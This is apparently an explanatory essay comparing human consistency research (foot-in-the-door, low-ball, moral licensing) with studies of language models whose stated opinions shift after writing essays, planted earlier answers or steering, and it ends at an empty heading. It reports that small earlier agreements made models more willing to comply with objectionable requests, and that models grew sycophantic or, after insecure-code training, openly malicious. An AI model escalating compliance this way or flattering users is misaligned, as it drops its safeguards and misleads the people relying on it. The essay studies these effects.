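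Students paid a dollar to sign saw themselves as less altruistic than unpaid students did, and fewer of them volunteered. Those told they were helpful people saw themselves as more altruistic, and more of them volunteered. In the Stanford experiment, a dollar was too little to explain lying to a stranger, but here it was apparently enough to explain signing, which takes almost no effort. Both results fit Bem's reasoning.

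Burger and Caldwell also found that the differences in self-image statistically accounted for the differences in volunteering. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the researchers could assign the payment and the praise but not the self-image. Dolinski knew of no other study that had found both the change in self-image and the greater compliance. Researchers had detected the change in self-image only right after the small request, never as late as the next day, and he suspects that filling in the questionnaire may itself produce the change.

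His main objection is that people keep getting other requests between the researcher's two. He had 12 students keep diaries for four days, and they recorded an average of 9.3 requests a day and granted 76% of them. Another 12 students reported each request by text message, with similar results. He argues that if every yes or no changed how people saw themselves, their view would keep changing all day, and a researcher's small request would soon lose its influence.

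This assumes that all requests are equally informative. Almost everyone tells a stranger the time, so doing it is no sign of unusual generosity. But this also counts against the self-perception account, because researchers deliberately choose small requests that most people grant. If, hypothetically, 95% of generous people and 85% of everyone else would sign a petition, a signature is very weak evidence of generosity, and someone who reasoned carefully from it would hardly change her opinion of herself.

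The self-perception account predicts a stronger effect when the initial request takes more effort, because a more demanding favour should give people better evidence about their own attitudes. Support for this prediction is mixed. Dillard and colleagues did not find the stronger effect, but Ferguson and colleagues cite Burger's later review as evidence that larger initial requests do work better.

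In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) found that students with a clear idea of themselves were more likely to help with a food drive after signing a letter about homelessness, while those with an unclear idea were less likely to. The same pattern appeared with different requests for another cause. In a third study, students' ratings of their own helpfulness changed in the same way, which Burger and Guadagno take as support for self-perception. The ratings do link self-image to compliance, but Bem's theory implies a larger effect in the students with an unclear self-image, because behaviour should matter most to people who are unsure what they are like.

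### When the same person asks again

In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or someone new make the large request, either immediately after the small one or two days later. Compliance was higher than in a control group in three of the four combinations, but lower when the same person made the large request immediately.

Self-perception alone does not easily explain this reversal, since the student has just done the favour and can hardly have forgotten it. More natural explanations are reactance and the feeling of having already done one's share for this person. In an ordinary chat with a language model, the same user makes one request after another without a break, the arrangement that backfired in people. A model that complied more and more under those conditions would differ from the students, so its behaviour would resemble the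 foot-in-the-door effect less than it seems to.

### Agreeing before the price goes up

In the low-ball procedure, people agree to something and only then learn that the terms are worse than they thought. A car dealer might settle on a price with a customer, then pretend to discover that the car costs $500 more. In a 1978 experiment, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take part in a study. Some learned that it started at seven in the morning only after they had agreed, and 53% of them turned up, compared with 24% of those who knew the time from the beginning.

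The low-ball technique differs from foot-in-the-door in that the person has usually only said yes before learning the full terms, and the requested act stays the same. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 published comparisons and found that 53.7% of people agreed after a low-ball, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms at the start. The true difference may be smaller, because most of the studies were small and unpublished ones were not included.

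Starting with a smaller request doesn't increase compliance if the request then grows too much. In one of the studies, the researchers wanted two dollars for a cancer charity. When they asked for $1.50 and then for another 50 cents, 40.5% of people gave the full amount, compared with 26.3% of those asked for two dollars directly. When they started at 50 cents, only 10.8% gave the full amount. Each group had fewer than 40 people, but across the literature, all four comparisons that failed to show higher compliance also involved a steep increase in the request.

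Burger and Caputo discuss three explanations for the effect. People may feel committed to the act, or to the person they promised, or they may worry about looking cheap or insincere if they back out. Burger and Richard Petty found in 1981 that the effect shrank or vanished when someone else announced the higher price, which suggests that people feel obligated to a particular person. In later experiments, people complied less when the requester interrupted them before they could say yes aloud. That fits a worry about appearances, but a spoken promise may also bind people more firmly than a silent decision.

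A new requester therefore weakens the low-ball effect, but restores the foot-in-the-door effect when there is no delay. The two techniques probably depend on different processes, even though both look like consistency. Isenberg and Brauer, in *Commitment and Consistency*, describe commitments as stronger when they are public, active, voluntary and irreversible. In the original low-ball experiments, the effect also depended on people feeling free to refuse the initial request. Those experiments had at most 48 people per group, and free choice did not affect attitudes in the 39-laboratory replication, so a larger test would be useful.

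### Putting more into a failing plan

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a course of action after it has started to go badly. Barry Staw demonstrated it in 1976 with 240 business students, who played an executive allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Some students chose which division to fund, while the others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. They then read that the funded division had done well or badly, and decided how much of a further $20 million it should get.

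Students gave that division about $13.1 million on average when their own choice had gone badly, compared with $9.4 million when the choice had been the predecessor's. Staw's explanation, which was close to dissonance theory, was that people responsible for a loss want to show that their decision was right, and more money might still turn the division round.

After good news, the funding given by students who had chosen the division and those who hadn't differed by less than a million dollars. The gap should have been larger if the choosers had simply thought their division was better from the start and still thought so after one bad report. This makes self-justification more plausible, though it doesn't rule out other motives, such as a fear of seeming indecisive. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled the later research in 2012 and also found more escalation among people responsible for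 the original decision, as well as many other influences on escalation.

### Moral licensing

People also sometimes behave worse after behaving well, which psychologists call moral licensing. In the best-known experiments, by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001), people who first had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were more willing to express a discriminatory preference in an imaginary hiring decision.

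Ferguson and colleagues describe two explanations for why people may behave worse after a good act. One is that the act earns moral credit, raising people's opinion of themselves enough that they can lapse without thinking too badly of themselves. The other is that the act provides credentials, which change how a later act looks. For example, a manager who has just hired a woman may feel sure that turning down the next one has nothing to do with her sex. In the credentials explanation, people draw much the same inference as in self-perception, "I am a fair person", but then behave in the opposite way. So we could not predict which way people would act next just from knowing what they had concluded about their character from an earlier act.

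Blanken and colleagues (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, found an average effect of d = 0.31, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed the literature with two methods that correct for missing studies. One reduced the average to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which is close to zero. A replication of Monin and Miller's work across many laboratories found licensing, but at d = 0.15 instead of the original 0.87.

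Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, randomly selected studies from this literature and ran preregistered online replications with two and a half times as many participants. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing, 4% consistency and 24% neither. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% consistency and 72% neither. The main finding is that most of the effects did not appear. Surprisingly, consistency was more common than licensing, even though the original experiments set out to produce licensing. Online studies may miss effects that depend on meeting people face to face.

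Some evidence suggests that moral licensing is mainly about reputation. On this account, a good deed helps because other people know about it and will judge the next act more leniently. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments, reports an average effect of 0.65 when someone was watching and 0.13 when nobody was.

Donnelly and colleagues list several of the many conditions that researchers have proposed to explain when people stay consistent and when they license themselves. People are supposed to stay consistent when they think about abstract traits, recall the distant past, feel committed to a value or have sacrificed something. They are supposed to license themselves when they think about concrete acts, recall recent ones, believe they have made progress or have sacrificed nothing. Daniel Effron and Paul Conway tried to unite such conditions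 by proposing that people stay consistent when the initial act makes morality seem central to who they are.

The evidence for these conditions is poor. Writing about their own good traits led people to give less to charity in one experiment but made them more generous in another. *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect* (2014) found no reduction in giving in two student samples. When other researchers repeated the experiment behind the claim about recent and distant acts, people who recalled a good deed gave more rather than less.

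Ferguson and colleagues found reliable licensing only when the later behaviour was actively bad, such as cheating (0.25 standard deviations), and not when people could only do less good. Under both the credit and the credentials explanations, we would expect licensing when people do less good, because that is easier to excuse. Reliable consistency appeared only in the foot-in-the-door studies. These differ from the rest in several ways, since people do a real favour and then face a larger request, so we cannot tell from the comparison which difference matters.

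Bad acts had a clearer effect. People who had done, recalled or imagined something bad went on to do more good than a control group, by 0.27 standard deviations, and Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, however, wrong answers in a language model's context made further wrong answers more likely, though an arithmetic mistake, unlike a bad act, gives no reason to make amends.

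## Two readings of a model that changes its attitude

In October 2024 Lehr and colleagues ran an induced-compliance experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It tested attitudes rather than running totals, so it was much closer to the human research. The researchers think the result shows a humanlike tendency towards consistency, but their critics think it shows only that a model's output depends on the preceding text, whoever wrote it.

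### Essays for and against Putin

The first study consisted of 150 separate conversations on the ChatGPT website. In 100 of them, the researchers said they needed essays of about 600 words presenting Vladimir Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They told the model it could "freely choose" which kind to write, but that they already had a few of one kind and needed more of the other. Psychologists give students the same mix of free choice and pressure. The researchers collected 50 essays for Putin and 50 against, and reran the rare conversations in which the model refused. In the other 50 conversations, the controls, the model wrote about the normal distribution (the bell curve).

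The researchers then introduced an unrelated task, asking the model to disregard the previous one and give its "true perceptions", based on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. It rated him on four seven-point scales: how good a leader he was, how good he was for Russia, how well his economic policies had worked, and how visionary he was. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no rating could influence another. In pilot studies, the model's opinion of Putin had varied between days and between accounts, so they ran the conversations in sets of three, one of each type, and kept each set to a single day and account.

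The model rated Putin more favourably after writing an essay for him and less favourably after writing one against him. Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings into one score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score was +1.04 after an essay for Putin, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after an essay against him. Compared with the controls, the score was higher by d = 2.16 after the favourable essay and lower by d = 1.80 after the critical one. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, the model rated Putin's leadership 1.5 scale points higher after choosing to praise him than after choosing to criticise him, and his effect on Russia 2 points higher. Essays about Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt gave the same result.

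Lehr and colleagues recognized that this change in attitude could have a mundane explanation. A language model continues text, and after 600 words praising someone, it will probably produce more praise. They called this a "context window effect", after the stretch of text a model can read at once. They reasoned that such an effect should be the same whether the model had chosen its side or been assigned one.

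### Choice and command

The second study tested this with 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Half the groups got the earlier wording. In the other half, the researchers told the model that it "must" write the essay they wanted, and repeated the demand at the end of the message with the words "I insist".

| Average rating of Putin, in standard deviations | Essay for Putin | Control essay | Essay against Putin |
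|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered to write | +0.85 | −0.10 | −0.91 |
| Told it could choose | +1.24 | 0.00 | −1.08 |
| Difference from control when ordered (d) | 2.01 | – | 1.37 |
| Difference from control when choosing (d) | 2.75 | – | 1.83 |

Choice made praise more effective by d = 0.98 and criticism more effective by d = 0.25. The effect on criticism is fragile, since it was significant in the model's verbal answers (p = 0.015) but not in its numerical ones (p = 0.07). The imbalance is partly due to the choice wording, which seems to have raised ratings slightly in every group, including the controls. This inflates the effect on praise and hides some of the effect on criticism. When each group is compared with its matching control group, choice added 0.29 standard deviations to the rise after praise and 0.27 to the fall after criticism, and both additions were significant. On the same measure,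 about three quarters of the shift occurred even when the model had no choice.

The model may have written better essays when it had a choice, and those essays may then have had more influence on its own ratings. To check, the researchers had another company's model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin on how highly the writer seemed to think of him, how favourably the essay portrayed him, how clear the writing was and how satisfying the argument would be. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, notes some small differences in quality, but adjusting for Claude's ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice.

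### A functional analogue of a self

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a self, meaning something that shapes its behaviour the way a sense of self shapes a person's. They argue that choice can only matter if there is someone who chose, at least as a point of reference. They think the model most likely mimics a human tendency it absorbed from human language, and they don't claim that it is conscious, has free will or feels dissonance as people do.

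The researchers' stated prediction was that choice would make no difference, and Lehr told Dolan that the team almost left it out of the early pilots because it seemed too far-fetched. That is some protection against wishful analysis. But it also means that nobody predicted the effect from an account of how language models work, and the idea of a self was added afterwards to explain it.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) takes up the same interpretation. It lists choice-dependent dissonance among several signs that models use some latent representation of an "I" as a reference point, and it also denies that the models are sentient. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that three recent models were more likely to comply after an earlier small agreement, which resembles the foot-in-the-door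 effect.

### The case for text conditioned on text

Jamie Cummins, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey answered the study in a short commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They first object to treating the context window as a rival hypothesis to a humanlike drive for consistency, because everything a model writes in a conversation depends on its context, and such a drive would have to work through the context too. The offer of a choice is also part of that context. Trivial changes in a prompt's format can alter a model's output dramatically, and nobody attributes those changes to a self. By this argument, Lehr and colleagues need a reason to think the words about choice work differently.

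Cummins and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether it matters that the model wrote the essay itself, as it should if the model brings its opinion into line with its own behaviour. They repeated the first Putin study, but in half of the conversations they put a finished essay into the user's message instead of asking the model to write one. They did this on the ChatGPT website, then through OpenAI's programming interface, and then with the whole dialogue inside a single message, where labels showed who had written what. In all three versions, the model's ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay, whether it had written the essay or only read it.

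So a model can shift without having done anything it might need to justify. Authorship could still make a difference, because the shift could be larger in one case than in the other. People also change their minds after reading other people's arguments, and Janis and King's evidence for self-persuasion was that speakers moved further than listeners. The equivalent evidence here would be a larger shift after essays the model wrote than after essays it was given.

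The commentary also leaves the effect of choice untested. Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, in which the model always had a choice, while Lehr and colleagues had based their argument on the second. Sensitivity to arbitrary wording could explain why the ratings differed between prompts that offered a choice and prompts that gave an order. It less obviously explains why the difference went in the direction dissonance researchers would expect, for both praise and criticism.

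Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, rejected the charge of anthropomorphism because they had written of mimicry and denied sentience from the start. They also presented new data that, in their view, invalidate the commentary's evidence. The most informative experiment would cross the two designs by having the model either write an essay or read one, after either offering it a choice or giving it an order. If choice strengthened the essay's effect only when the model wrote it, general sensitivity to wording would be a poor explanation. If choice strengthened the effect equally in both cases, it would be hard to argue that the model was adjusting its views to its own acts.

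The way models are trained also supports the commentary's view that text is conditioned on text. During training, a model gets better at predicting the next word by picking up patterns that run through a document, such as a rhyme scheme, a political slant or a habit of getting sums wrong. In-context learning is the same ability applied in a conversation. This ability would also explain why GPT-4o didn't ignore its essay when the researchers asked it to, since the request left all 600 words in the context and added a sentence about them.

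Sinha and colleagues found that planting mistakes in a model's running totals led it to make more mistakes. The result is good evidence for this view because consistency has little to do with it. A person who has praised a dictator may want to believe the praise, but a wrong sum gives a model no opinion to defend, and repeating the error doesn't make the earlier one look any better. If self-conditioning occurs even in arithmetic, the essay might shift the ratings in the same way, without any pull towards consistency.

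Text written by other people also changes models' opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried several persuasion techniques on GPT-5 and other models. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7% of cases when the persuader supplied relevant facts, and in 65.7% when the persuader appealed to empathy. Beliefs also shifted when the models only read. When the reading was on progressive topics, any shift usually came early, even if the text went on much longer.

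### Where simple conditioning falls short

This view is weak because it can fit almost any result. If the model had ignored its essay, or had shifted its attitude against it, that output would also have been text conditioned on text. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, complain that people who call language models "just" next-token predictors often don't specify which capacity the models are supposed to lack. Their complaint applies here. The model predicts the next word on every account, and the disagreement is about what the prediction depends on.

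The view can be tested only if it is made more definite, for instance as the claim that output takes on the slant of whatever came before it. Wang and Koch (2026) provide a test of that version in *Beyond Sycophancy*. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and had them answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They then gave each dilemma again, with the model's first answer and an argument for a different one.

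The models moved much more towards answers near their own than towards distant ones. In 157 trials with an argument for an answer at least four points from its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted that answer, although its answers still moved slightly towards it. In a smaller test with factual questions, distance made no reliable difference in three of the four models, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move at all. How much a text shifts an answer therefore depends on both the text's content and what the model would otherwise have answered. A sensible version of the conditioning view can allow for this, but then the slant of the context is no longer enough to predict every shift.

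### Closer to the textbook than people are

In a replication with several thousand students at 39 laboratories, Vaidis and colleagues found that writing an essay contrary to one's own views shifted attitudes, but that being free to choose whether to write it made no difference. In the two studies of GPT-4o, both the essay and the choice had an effect. GPT-4o's response to choice was therefore closer to the textbook account of human behavior than the students' was.

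The d values exaggerate the contrast between GPT-4o and people. Lehr and colleagues call their effects enormous by human standards, and measured in d, GPT-4o's shift after a free choice was seven to eleven times the students'. But students differ widely in what they think of tuition fees, while all of GPT-4o's answers came from one model reading nearly the same words, so their spread was bound to be small and the d values large. As a share of the scale, the students moved by about 6% compared with the neutral group. On the two questions for which the Harvard Gazette gives figures, GPT-4o moved by about 12% and 17%, or two to three times as much as the students, if we split the gap between praise and criticism evenly.

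The orders also differed in strength. The prompts to GPT-4o used "must" and "I insist", while experimenters in the laboratory studies simply told students to write. Eddie Harmon-Jones, who co-wrote the GPT-4o study, objected that those students had felt too free. If he is right, people might show the effect of choice after a firmer order, and the contrast with GPT-4o would shrink.

GPT-4o also departed from textbook dissonance theory, in which an external justification such as an order should reduce attitude change. Most of its shift appeared even under orders. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may be a separate context window effect, with choice adding a humanlike effect to it. On that reading, the humanlike effect accounts for about a quarter of the shift.

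It is also unclear whether this quarter resembles dissonance. At most one of the two essays can have contradicted what GPT-4o would have said about Putin at first. If its starting opinion was mildly critical, as some of its answers suggest, the critical essay agreed with it and should have caused no dissonance. Yet choice strengthened the effect of both essays by nearly the same amount. Self-perception theory explains this better, because a freely written essay is evidence of its author's opinion whichever side it takes. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper also found that choice strengthened the effect of essays supporting positions their students already accepted.

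### Did the model learn the textbook?

Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that dissonance, unlike bias against social groups, "isn't known to be embedded in language". But it is embedded in psychology textbooks and articles, which have described induced compliance for more than sixty years, nearly always with the lesson that free choice matters. A model trained on them could have learned how participants in such experiments are supposed to behave, and the prompts closely resembled the instructions those participants receive.

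The human replication makes it more plausible that GPT-4o is imitating what psychologists believed about people. If people don't change their attitudes more after free choices, ordinary writing may not contain that tendency for a model to learn. But people do excuse themselves by saying they had no choice, and they expect others to stand by what they volunteered. A model could learn to connect free choice with sincerity from millions of such remarks, even if students who choose to write a five-minute essay don't change their attitudes more than students who are told to.

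Textbook knowledge of these experiments is apparently not enough to make a model reproduce their results. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 play participants in simulated versions of classic experiments. One was the Stanford peg-turning study, with the payments raised to $5 and $200. Another was Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment, in which people rated products, chose one of two to take home and rated them all again. Brehm's participants raised their rating of the chosen product by 0.86 points after a difficult choice and 0.47 after an easy one. Gemma 2 with no special instructions raised it by 0.20 and 0.02, and Matyas and colleagues report that it showed no attitude change in any of the experiments.

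The expected effects appeared only when the researchers had the model follow steps taken from a theory. In the version based on Festinger, the model listed the character's attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts with the character's behaviour, and resolved any that seemed important. It then raised the chosen product's rating by 1.18 points after a difficult choice and 0.15 after an easy one. Versions based on Aronson and Bem also produced the classic patterns. The researchers had to adjust every version repeatedly by hand. At one stage they started every character in a café, and some became uneasy merely because a café did not suit their personality.

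Gemma 2's training data very probably included descriptions of the peg-turning experiment, so its failure to reproduce the result is some evidence against the explanation that models learn these effects from textbooks. The failure is also a problem for the simplest form of conditioning, because the character's agreement to call the task enjoyable was in the context when the model rated the task. But the same context described the task as tedious. Gemma 2 was also writing in the third person about a fictional character, and the researchers had inserted the decision to praise the task as a memory, whereas GPT-4o responded as itself and wrote the essay in full. A more direct test of the textbook explanation would take findings that textbooks still present as fact but that large replications have failed to confirm, and compare them with real regularities in behaviour that few people have written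 about. A model that had learned from textbooks should show the first set more reliably than the second.

### What else the offer of choice changes

Lehr and colleagues describe their prompts as identical apart from the choice, but the wording differs in several other ways. When they gave the model a choice, they asked for an essay arguing that Putin was "either a good or a bad leader", so whatever the essay concluded looks like the writer's own opinion. When they gave an order, they specified which side to argue, so the essay looks like an assignment. A reader guessing the writer's real opinion of Putin from the two conversations would give more weight to the essay written by choice. A model could do the same when inferring what this writer would say next, without any drive to be consistent.

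The tone differs as well. People usually insist when they expect resistance, so "I insist" suggests a reluctant writer, who would probably return to his own opinion once the task was over. The order also left out the remark that the researchers had enough essays on the other side. A polite request for an essay in favour of Putin, with no offer of choice and no insistence, would show how much of the difference comes from the offer and how much from the pressure.

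GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted more after the gentler request for an essay than after the order. This counts against one simple alternative, that GPT-4o gave the ratings it thought the user wanted. If it had, the order should have produced the larger shift, because a user who insists on praise makes their wishes clear. The result favours some account in which the reason for writing the essay matters.

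The check on essay quality is also incomplete, because four ratings can't capture everything in a 600-word essay, and the model had the full text in its context when it rated Putin. Essays written by choice may have differed in ways that Claude's scores missed, such as how many reservations they included or how they ended. Researchers could settle this by swapping the essays, so that those written under orders followed the prompt offering a choice, and those written by choice followed the prompt giving orders. If the ratings of Putin then varied with the prompt, the effect of choice would come from how the model interprets the circumstances of the essay, and if they varied with the essay, it would come from the text.

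### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Putin experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Lehr told Dolan it was an open question whether other models would behave the same way. The closest evidence comes from another of Wang and Koch's experiments, which used the same moral dilemmas and included models from both generations.

This time they gave no argument. They told the model that someone had previously chosen an answer that was not the model's own first choice, and varied only who had supposedly chosen it. They then checked whether that answer had become more probable than the model's original first choice. For GPT-4o this happened in 91% of trials when the answer was supposedly its own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. The contrast depended heavily on the word "your". In a smaller set of trials, GPT-4o switched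 80.6% of the time with the phrase "Note that your previous answer was" and 13.3% of the time when "your" was left out.

That is a serious problem for the claim that text has the same effect whoever wrote it. The planted answer was identical each time, but its effect depended almost entirely on whom it was attributed to. But GPT-4o had never given the answer, so it had no past act to be consistent with, only a sentence attributing the answer to it. A forgetful person who trusted such a sentence might repeat the answer without any discomfort, assuming they had had reasons for it.

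Wang and Koch then presented the dilemma again with an argument for the model's original favourite. In the trials where the model had switched, GPT-4o still preferred the planted answer 26% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 47% of the time. Wang and Koch see this as closer to commitment, with the model defending a position because it had adopted it a round earlier. Their procedure doesn't support that reading well, because the second request was an independent call that repeated the sentence about the planted answer, and that sentence alone could have led the model to prefer the answer again. GPT-4o's results at this stage also barely depended on whether the planted answer was attributed to GPT-4o itself, the user or another AI, although people hold more firmly to commitments they have made themselves.

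Newer models were much less influenced by a supposed earlier answer. GPT-5.4 switched to it in 12% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19% and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42%. An answer attributed to the model itself still had more influence than one attributed to another AI, but for GPT-5.4 the difference was only five percentage points. Wang and Koch link the decline to training against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says. They did not test this, and the newer models are also more capable. If the decline extends to essays, it would count against the idea that the influence comes simply from human language, since newer models also learn from human writing. The later stages of training could then weaken the influence considerably, whether or not developers intended it.

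## Inferring a character from one's own transcript

When a sentence falsely described an answer as GPT-4o's own, the model often switched to that answer. This makes sense if the model uses the conversation as evidence about who is speaking and continues as that speaker.

The idea that a model infers its character from its own transcript is close to Bem's self-perception theory, and neither requires discomfort. Training corresponds to the inner cues in Bem's theory, because it makes some characters much more likely than others before the conversation begins, and the transcript corresponds to the record of behaviour. A few odd replies should have little effect on a trait that training has fixed firmly, but they could have a large effect if training has left the trait open.

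### A character with gaps

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *the void* (2025) that training leaves much of the assistant's character open. Developers ask for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but that doesn't determine much about its sense of humour or how it talks to someone who is lonely. The model fills in these details from patterns in its training text, including what people have written about earlier assistants. Ko and Geiping use this argument to explain drift. They suggest that without a human partner, the character moves towards whatever training reinforced most.

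The essay is mainly about how training forms a character. One reader asked whether a model's behaviour also changes its picture of itself during a conversation, as seems to happen in people, or only during training, or not at all.

Marks and colleagues also start from training. They predict that training a model to give reply y to message x will make it generally more like the sort of character who would give that reply. In one of their examples, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. The two are otherwise unrelated, but a nineteenth-century writer would plausibly have done both. Similarly, models trained to insert security flaws into code have gone on to express a wish to harm people.

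These results help to distinguish inferring what a speaker is like from continuing a pattern. A model that only continued the pattern would produce more old bird names, while a model that made inferences about the speaker should also change in traits the examples never showed, provided those traits tend to occur in people alongside the ones shown.

### Adding up the evidence

In an invented example, an assistant has either a careful or a careless character. The careless character replies without checking a fact in 60% of turns, and the careful one does so in 20%. Training has reduced the starting probability of the careless character to 1%.

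Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so here they start at 1 to 99. Each turn multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable that turn is from the careless character than from the careful one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

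log odds of a character = prior log odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios of the turns

A lapse has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3, so every lapse triples the odds.

| Lapses in a row | Odds that the speaker is careless | Probability | Chance that the next turn is a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% | 21% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% | 23% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% | 29% |
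| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% | 38% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% | 48% |

The last column gives the chance of another lapse, averaged over both characters and weighted by their current probabilities. After five lapses it is 0.71 × 60% + 0.29 × 20%, or about 48%. The first two lapses raise this chance by only three percentage points and the next three raise it by 25, so steady evidence can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

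Turns without a lapse are also evidence. The careless character behaves well in 40% of turns and the careful one in 80%, so each turn without a lapse halves the odds that the speaker is careless. If there are five such turns alongside the five lapses, the probability that the speaker is careless is only 7%.

### Acts that carry no information

Now suppose the user tells the assistant to answer without checking anything, and either character would obey 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 95/95, or 1, and its logarithm is 0, so the odds stay the same however often the assistant obeys. Bem explained the effect of external justification in the same way.

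The excuse depends on the assumption that both characters would obey. Suppose the careless character obeys an order 95% of the time and the careful one 80%. Each act of obedience then has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, and five of them raise the probability of carelessness from 1% to about 2.3%. If the order were dangerous and the careful character would obey it only 5% of the time, a single act of obedience would raise the probability from 1% to 16%. Small requests that any character would grant should therefore do little to make the assistant grant a large one, and requests near the limit of what it will do should have the most effect.

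Marks and colleagues report a close parallel in training. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model malicious in general. Developers call this inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

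But unlike a conversation, training changes a model's weights, so discounting in training doesn't prove that models discount in context. Marks and colleagues do cite experiments that link the two, in which training data, standing instructions and examples in the context all changed traits such as malice or flattery through the same patterns of internal activity.

When Lehr and colleagues ordered GPT-4o to write the essay, about three quarters of its shift on Putin remained, which is more than this account would suggest. If both an admirer and a critic of Putin would have obeyed, the essay should have revealed nothing about the writer. GPT-4o may only partly discount an essay written under orders, as the human observers in Jones and Harris's experiment did when they judged assigned essays. Or most of the shift may have nothing to do with inferring a speaker.

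### Fitting the formula to a model

Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on conversations in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They use "belief" to mean the probability of a character, as implied by a model's answers, and don't claim that the model has beliefs as people do.

Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights. They used five sets of 1,000 statements, each set associated with one character: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who thinks life has no meaning. In each exchange, the user asked whether the assistant would say one of the statements, and the assistant answered yes or no. The researchers filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the character would, then measured the probability that its next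 answer would also fit the character.

They also changed the model from inside, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that pushes it towards or away from the character. This is called activation steering. In their account it changes the prior odds, while the examples in the context supply the evidence. The full formula is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of planted answers and m the strength of the steering. The researchers estimated the other four numbers from the model's behaviour. The starting log odds are b, the effect of a unit of steering is a, and γ is the weight of the evidence. The remaining number, α, makes later answers count for less. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 answers would have the weight of only ten.

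The formula predicted the model's answers well, with an average correlation of 0.98 between predicted and observed probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the planted character to become the more likely one (r = 0.97). As in the table of lapses, the model's answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. Steering against the character delayed the change, and steering towards it brought the change forward.

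Discounting later answers departs from the simple sum, in which every answer counts in full, but it can be reasonable if the answers aren't independent. In the basil conversation, the assistant made its second quip after the first had made the user laugh, so the second is weaker evidence of the assistant's natural manner.

The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks that Llama infers a speaker's character. Bigelow and colleagues got similar results on a task that involves no character, in which the model learned to label the mood of financial news with scrambled labels. In both cases, Llama may simply have learned a rule for answering. A better test would put a narcissist's answers in the transcript and then measure something those answers don't cover, such as how the model gives gardening advice.

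The formula also best describes averages over many answers, and it treats the character as either present or absent, with nothing in between. Most importantly for drift, the researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves, whereas in an ordinary conversation the model writes them.

### Why the average stays where it is

Suppose the assistant in the invented example is equally likely to be careless or careful. The chance of a lapse on the next turn is then halfway between 60% and 20%, or 40%. A lapse raises the probability of carelessness to 75%, and a clean turn lowers it to 33%. If the model's own forecast decides which happens, the average afterwards is

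0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33⅓% = 50%

which is where it began. The same is true from any starting point and after any number of turns. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The average lapse rate stays at 40% too, because it depends only on the average probability.

Individual conversations do change, but in opposite directions. After ten turns, the probability of carelessness is at least 88% in about 43% of conversations and at most 17% in another 47%. Someone reading one transcript from the first group would see the assistant getting steadily worse, but a second transcript from the same model would be about as likely to show it getting steadily better.

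A model that infers its character afresh at every turn would produce the same transcripts, with the same frequencies, as one that draws a character at random before the conversation and plays it throughout. If the careless character has a starting probability of 1%, the model would play it in one conversation in a hundred. Five lapses in a row at the start would occur in about one conversation in 900, so an experimenter who plants them is showing the model a history it would rarely have produced.

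### Evidence the model made itself

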